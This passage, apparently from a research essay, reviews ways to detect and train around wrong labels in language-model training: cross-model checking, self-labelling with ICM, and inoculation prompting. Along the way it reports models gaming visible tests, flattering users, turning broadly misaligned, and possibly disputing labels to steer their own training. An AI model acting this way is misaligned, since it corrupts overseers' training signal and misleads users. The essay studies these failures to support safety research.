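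*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same answer more often if they share a developer or basic design, and also if they are more accurate. Choosing a checker from another developer should therefore help, but probably less as both models improve.

To estimate how many errors the method has missed, a developer also has to check some labels that the model agrees with. With the more accurate model in the example, ten of the 941 agreed labels are wrong, so a random check of 300 would find about three. That gives a rough estimate of the remaining error rate, but random checking would be a slow way to correct every wrong label. Checking questions about known misconceptions first should find more errors.

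### Models already trained on the wrong labels

Fine-tuning a model on a wrong label can remove the disagreement that would have exposed the error. Nahum and colleagues saw signs of this in a small language model trained on their original labels. Among the examples whose labels turned out to be wrong, 58% of the texts were consistent with their source, but the model classified only 36% as consistent because the faulty labels had trained it to find too few. They also point out that a model that had memorised a dataset would tend to reproduce the dataset's errors instead of detecting them.

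Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores chatbot replies, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected in tests of human preferences, compared with 38% for similar models. Its 40 million training pairs came from public datasets, which may have included those labels. Its developers might also have tuned it too closely to the tests. The models' answers alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

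A model can sometimes help find wrong labels even after training on them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested this with image labels. Its score separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.99 when the errors were random, even at a noise rate of 60%. Real human mistakes were harder to detect, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.97. These were image models, so the result may not carry over to factual questions.

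The safest approach is to record the model's answers before fine-tuning, or to keep a copy of the model from that stage.

### Training on the model's own answers

Some researchers have gone further and replaced the supervisor's labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned pretrained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It gives each set the score

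U = α · P − I

The model predicts each question's label from all the other labelled examples, and *P* is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to the chosen labels. *I* is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct, and α sets the balance between *P* and *I*. If a set marks most myths as false but marks the claim that people use only 10% of their brains as true, *P* should be lower, because the other labels lead the model to give "true" a low probability.

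The search begins with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, the algorithm picks a question, gives it the label the model considers most likely given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and does so more often as the search continues. It can return to earlier questions, so it can recover from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

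The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning Llama models on three kinds of label:

| Task | Correct labels | The model's own labels (ICM) | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The first row is the most relevant to wrong factual labels, because TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong. The pretrained model could separate misconceptions from facts almost as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels. However, Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that Llama's pretraining data included the test's answers. On the gender task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have left much of the model's ability unused.

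The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. It did as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. They suspect the human labels were more accurate in those two subjects.

Another comparison used labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had their errors placed at random. Models trained on these labels did worse than models trained on ICM's. One likely reason is that ICM's mistakes match the model's existing beliefs, so they don't train it to contradict those beliefs. A model trained on ICM's labels should stay honest, but its false beliefs will go uncorrected.

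*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Many sets of labels could fit the small amount of supervision, and choosing the set to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole protects against overfitting. The pretrained model is a good guide because it has learned from the largest available sample of text. But that text also contains people's misconceptions, and the theory gives no reason to expect the most coherent labels to leave them out.

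The same worry arose with contrast-consistent search, since a supervisor's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this problem in several methods, including a relative of ICM that uses less compute, but not ICM itself. When the prompts for mathematics problems included a character who agreed with one of two solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, the task was to label factual correctness, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning more closely.

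The methods were also overconfident. Given a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions, they were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the solutions. The experiments used Llama models from 2024, and newer models might do better. But a developer who has no trusted labels wouldn't notice these failures, because the methods' labels would look coherent either way.

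### Keeping a check on the model

A supervisor's labels are partly meant to correct the model. If a developer adopts the model's answer whenever it confidently disagrees with a label, the labels can't correct its confident mistakes. A model trying to influence its own training could also dispute correct labels or accept wrong ones that suited its aims. Canavan and colleagues mention this kind of deliberate interference as a problem their experiments did not cover.

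This is a strong objection to replacing all the supervisor's labels with the model's. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that people would still have to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended. The objection is weaker when people use the model's disagreement only to choose which labels to check. The supervisor's label then stands unless a reviewer finds evidence against it, so a model that disputes correct labels mostly wastes the reviewer's time.

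That protection depends on reviewers reaching their own conclusions. In the RLHF experiments on reading questions, people with little time accepted many of a model's well-argued wrong answers. Reviewers should therefore look up the facts before they read the model's argument. A developer could also add some disputed labels that experts have already confirmed to each batch and count how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. McAleese and colleagues used planted bugs in a similar way to test their critic.

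Some labels can't be checked by looking up facts. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues invented a person who preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at predicting this person's choices. The model had no way of knowing about the preference, and its own opinion of the poems was not evidence that the labels were wrong. When a label records what someone wants, the model's disagreement may be a reason to ask whether they meant it, but the label should stand if they did.

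## Training on imperfect labels without teaching falsehood

Some wrong labels will remain after checking, but a developer can still influence what the model learns from them.

One method chooses between the label and the model's own answer for each question. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the strong model first learns to predict whether it can answer a question. If it predicts that it can, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on a version of the weak label smoothed across related questions. Like the confidence loss, this method leaves the model's confident mistakes uncorrected.

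Inoculation prompting keeps the training answers but changes the prompts. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or explains the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Two groups developed the idea separately in 2025.

### Requesting the behaviour during training

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

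The researchers also tried the method on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but the model still wrote insecure code. A similar instruction about malice might therefore stop wrong labels from making a model harmful, but the model could still repeat the falsehoods unless the instruction described them.

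In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models could still learn something useful from flawed data:

| Training task | Unwanted behaviour | What the added instruction said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Code that passes only the visible test | To write code that works only on that test | Two of four instructions left the model better at coding than before training |
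| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for any review that mentions ambiance | That such reviews have higher ratings | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | To behave as if the user's answer is correct | Less agreement, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Insults | To write a mean, disrespectful reply | Less harassment with four of five instructions |

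The coding result is the most striking because every solution in that training set was a cheat. The model probably learned the language's syntax and how to follow instructions from those solutions without copying the cheating.

### Why a request can protect the model

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the prompt already makes a Spanish answer likely, the loss on that answer is low, and training does little to make the model answer in Spanish regardless of the prompt.

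In one experiment, researchers first taught a small model that a character called Alice speaks German. The instruction "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation prompt for German answers. It did not work on a model that had never learned about Alice, so the instruction's effect depends on what it leads the model to expect.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly and found that inoculation prompts lower it on answers that show the unwanted trait. The prompts also shrank the usual push towards the trait inside the model almost to zero. But when the researchers removed that part of the training signal altogether, inoculation worked as well as before, so the shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

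Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for how much of a trait the model shows afterwards without the instruction:

T_after = T_before + k(T_labels − T_prompt)

T_before is the trait's original level, T_labels is its level in the training answers, and T_prompt is the level the instruction produces before training. *k* is the share of the change that remains when the instruction is removed. Suppose a model flatters users 5% of the time, the training answers always flatter them, and *k* is 1. Ordinary training raises flattery to 100%. If the model is instead trained with an instruction that already makes it flatter users 80% of the time, only 20 points are left to learn, and flattery rises to 25% once the instruction is removed.

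The formula assumes that training continues until the model fully matches the answers. It also suggests a way to compare candidate instructions before training, by measuring how strongly each one brings out the behaviour. This predicted success moderately well in four tests, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. It fails if the model doesn't follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions requesting harmful advice often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused.

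The same method can also keep a model from learning wanted traits. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, presumably because playful replies tend to be empathetic anyway.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make whatever the model learns depend on that prompt, including the traits the developer wants. They conclude that this explains part of the benefit of inoculation prompting in at least some experiments. In Grant's main tests, however, neutral prompts gave almost no protection, so the meaning of the instruction must matter too.

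Rewording the instruction from example to example can recover some of the wanted learning, but it often weakens the protection. Grant and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when training on malicious answers written in capitals. A fixed instruction blocked nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals. With three instructions chosen at random, the model used capitals 55% of the time, compared with 99% after ordinary training, but it learned more of the malice than with the fixed instruction.

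### Flattering and wrong answers

In the experiment on greatest common divisors, Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 1,000 conversations in which a user proposed a solution and the assistant praised it, then worked through the problem. The user was always right, so every training answer was true. The harm appeared when users were wrong and the model agreed with them anyway. The results depended heavily on the wording of the instruction:

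| Added instruction | Agreement with wrong users |
|---|---|
| "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | Much lower |
| "Respond as if the above solution is correct." | Reduced far less |
| "Give a response praising the user." | Little or no improvement |
| "Answer in English." | Little or no improvement |

Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but the model kept accepting wrong answers. The method seems to suppress the behaviour that the instruction brings out and little else. For wrong labels, an instruction about which claims the supervisor accepts would probably be more useful than an instruction to be agreeable.

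Inoculation reduced flattery in later studies, but their findings differ on whether the model then tells the truth. On Grant's 100-point scale for sycophancy, ordinary training on flattering replies produced a score of 94.1, while inoculation with nine instructions, each used alone, produced an average of 5.6. *Inoculate or reflect*, a blog post, repeated the divisor experiment with Qwen3 8B. The model agreed with wrong users 52% of the time after ordinary training and 5% after inoculation. It still agreed with correct users 85% of the time, so it wasn't disagreeing with everyone.

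*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested 16 instructions on a version of the task designed to rule out shortcuts. Placing the instruction after the user's message reduced agreement by an average of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 55. But the model corrected the user's mistake in fewer than 0.6% of its replies under every condition. Instead it refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while repeating the mistake. *Inoculate or reflect* excluded replies without a clear verdict from its percentages, so its 5% figure could leave out some of these evasive replies. It also used one model and a single training run, while the first study repeated each condition four times. A test on factual labels should therefore count correct answers as well as measure the drop in false ones.

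Dubiński and colleagues trained models on "Obvious Lies", a dataset that pairs 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers. The training instruction told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. After training, GPT-4.1 appeared well behaved on the usual tests for misalignment when the instruction was removed. With the instruction, it gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of questions unrelated to trivia when another model had written the training answers, and to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. The researchers did not report whether the model still answered trivia correctly without the instruction, which is what a developer with wrong factual labels would most want to know.

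Including written reasoning in the training answers reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers under the training instruction from 18.4% in the basic version of the experiment to 3.1%. The researchers suggest that the reasoning gave the model a harmless explanation for each wrong answer, such as that the user had asked for one.

### Asking what the annotator would mark

Developers can avoid asking a model to state falsehoods during training by replacing "What is correct?" in the prompt with "What would this annotator mark as correct?" and describing the annotator. If the annotator is a teacher who believes that people use only 10% of their brains, the model can answer that the teacher would mark that claim as true, while still believing it is false. This need not be a lie, because the answer is about the teacher's opinion.

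The new question also turns the wrong label into a true answer, since the teacher did mark the claim as correct. The model no longer has to contradict its own belief to match the label. If misalignment comes from such contradictions, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect, the new question should prevent it.

The effect on training can be large. A model that gives "true" a probability of only 3% when asked whether the claim is correct has a loss of about 3.5 on the wrong label. If it is instead asked what one of Dekker's British teachers would mark, and gives "true" a probability of 65%, the share of definite verdicts that accepted the claim, its loss on the same label is only 0.43. Training pushes the model's prediction in proportion to its distance from the label, so the push shrinks from 97 points to 35. A "false" label pushes the prediction 65 points the other way, but only 35% of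 definite verdicts are "false", so the pushes cancel over many teachers (0.65 × 35 = 0.35 × 65).

All this is an inference, because none of the inoculation experiments above trained a model on people's factual mistakes with a question like this. The closest is the restaurant review experiment, where telling the model that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings worked better than telling it to give those reviews higher ratings. But the ratings were not mistakes, since Wichers and colleagues created the pattern by choosing which reviews to include. Slocum's experiments with false facts also offer some support, since models told to pretend during training gave true answers once the instruction was removed.

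The formula also predicts that labels repeating common misconceptions would teach the model little, because it can already predict them. Labels it can't predict would still change its answers, whether they are correct facts it didn't know or careless slips. The main risk is that the model learns a correct new fact only as something the annotator believes, and doesn't use it when someone asks what is true.

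### When nobody knows which labels are wrong

The annotator question works equally well for right and wrong labels, so the developer can use it for the whole dataset. Using an inoculation prompt on good examples also seems fairly safe. Wichers and colleagues found that adding their inoculation prompts to clean data did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions in general.

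In one of Tan's experiments, half of the training examples contained insecure code and were marked by an unusual string of characters in their prompts. An instruction describing the assistant as malicious had little effect when it applied to every example. It worked when it described the assistant as malicious only if the prompt contained something unusual, even without naming the string or identifying the bad examples.

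The developer still needs to know what kind of error to expect. When Wichers and colleagues named the wrong feature of the restaurant reviews, such as food instead of ambiance, the instruction helped much less. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* warns that if the developer has only a general idea of what to prevent, inoculation may be no better than other changes to the training signal. The annotator question may partly avoid this problem, because a model that knows what teachers tend to believe can work out the specific errors itself. The question would help less if the annotator's mistakes were unusual.

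Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, combined inoculation with a small set of examples known to be good. These made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of the training. They gave the good examples a variety of ordinary prompts and added the inoculation prompt to everything else. In all six experiments, one of them on sycophancy, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour.

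Mistakenly treating a bad example as good made the unwanted behaviour noticeably more common, but the opposite mistake made little difference. A developer with 1,000 labels could therefore verify 50 carefully, train on those with the question "What is correct?", and use the annotator question for the other 950. Any label still in doubt should go in the larger group.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

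Inoculation makes the unwanted behaviour less common by default, but the model can still produce it. In *Inoculate or reflect*, the instruction "Always agree with the user" raised agreement with wrong users from 12% to 97%. Even harmless prompts can trigger unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, and the model later gave misaligned answers when they told it to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompt did not affect the original model.

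Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which prompts make inoculated models give misaligned answers. Their models gave such answers 1.2% of the time with no added prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. For other prompts, the best predictor was how closely the model's internal activity matched its activity during training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in wording. A developer could use this measure to choose which prompts to test before release.

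Another option is preventative steering, which adds a trait's persona vector to the model's internal activity during training instead of adding an instruction to the prompt, as inoculation does. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* reports that the two methods prevented emergent misalignment equally well, but that particular prompts brought back less of it after steering.

These risks may be smaller for factual labels. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well for behaviour the model strongly associates with malice, and an ordinary teacher's mistakes have little to do with malice. They note that Anthropic reported reductions in emergent misalignment of 75 to 90% from using inoculation against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun using the method to train Claude. The risks may also be smaller because most labels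 are correct. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones, the prompt's effect in bringing back the behaviour fell roughly in proportion.

### Keeping the two questions apart

Training a model to predict annotators trains the skill that Christiano's human simulator relies on. If the training never includes "What is correct?", the loss doesn't penalise a model that also answers that question with the annotator's opinion. A strong model already has much of this skill from pretraining, so leaving out the annotator question wouldn't remove it. But the extra practice could make the model more likely to use the skill where it isn't wanted.

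The verified labels are the best protection if they include misconceptions. A verified label of "false" on the 10% claim, paired with the plain question, distinguishes the truth from the annotator's opinion. A label on a question the annotator gets right can't do this, because the two answers are the same. Even with misconceptions included, the model could learn the verified answers as exceptions.

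A developer can test for this by asking both questions about misconceptions that were not in the training data. A model that distinguishes the two questions should predict that the teacher would mark the claim "true" and still call it false when asked directly. The developer should also ask the direct question in settings that resemble the annotation task, such as helping a teacher mark homework, because the model is most likely to repeat the annotator's answers there.
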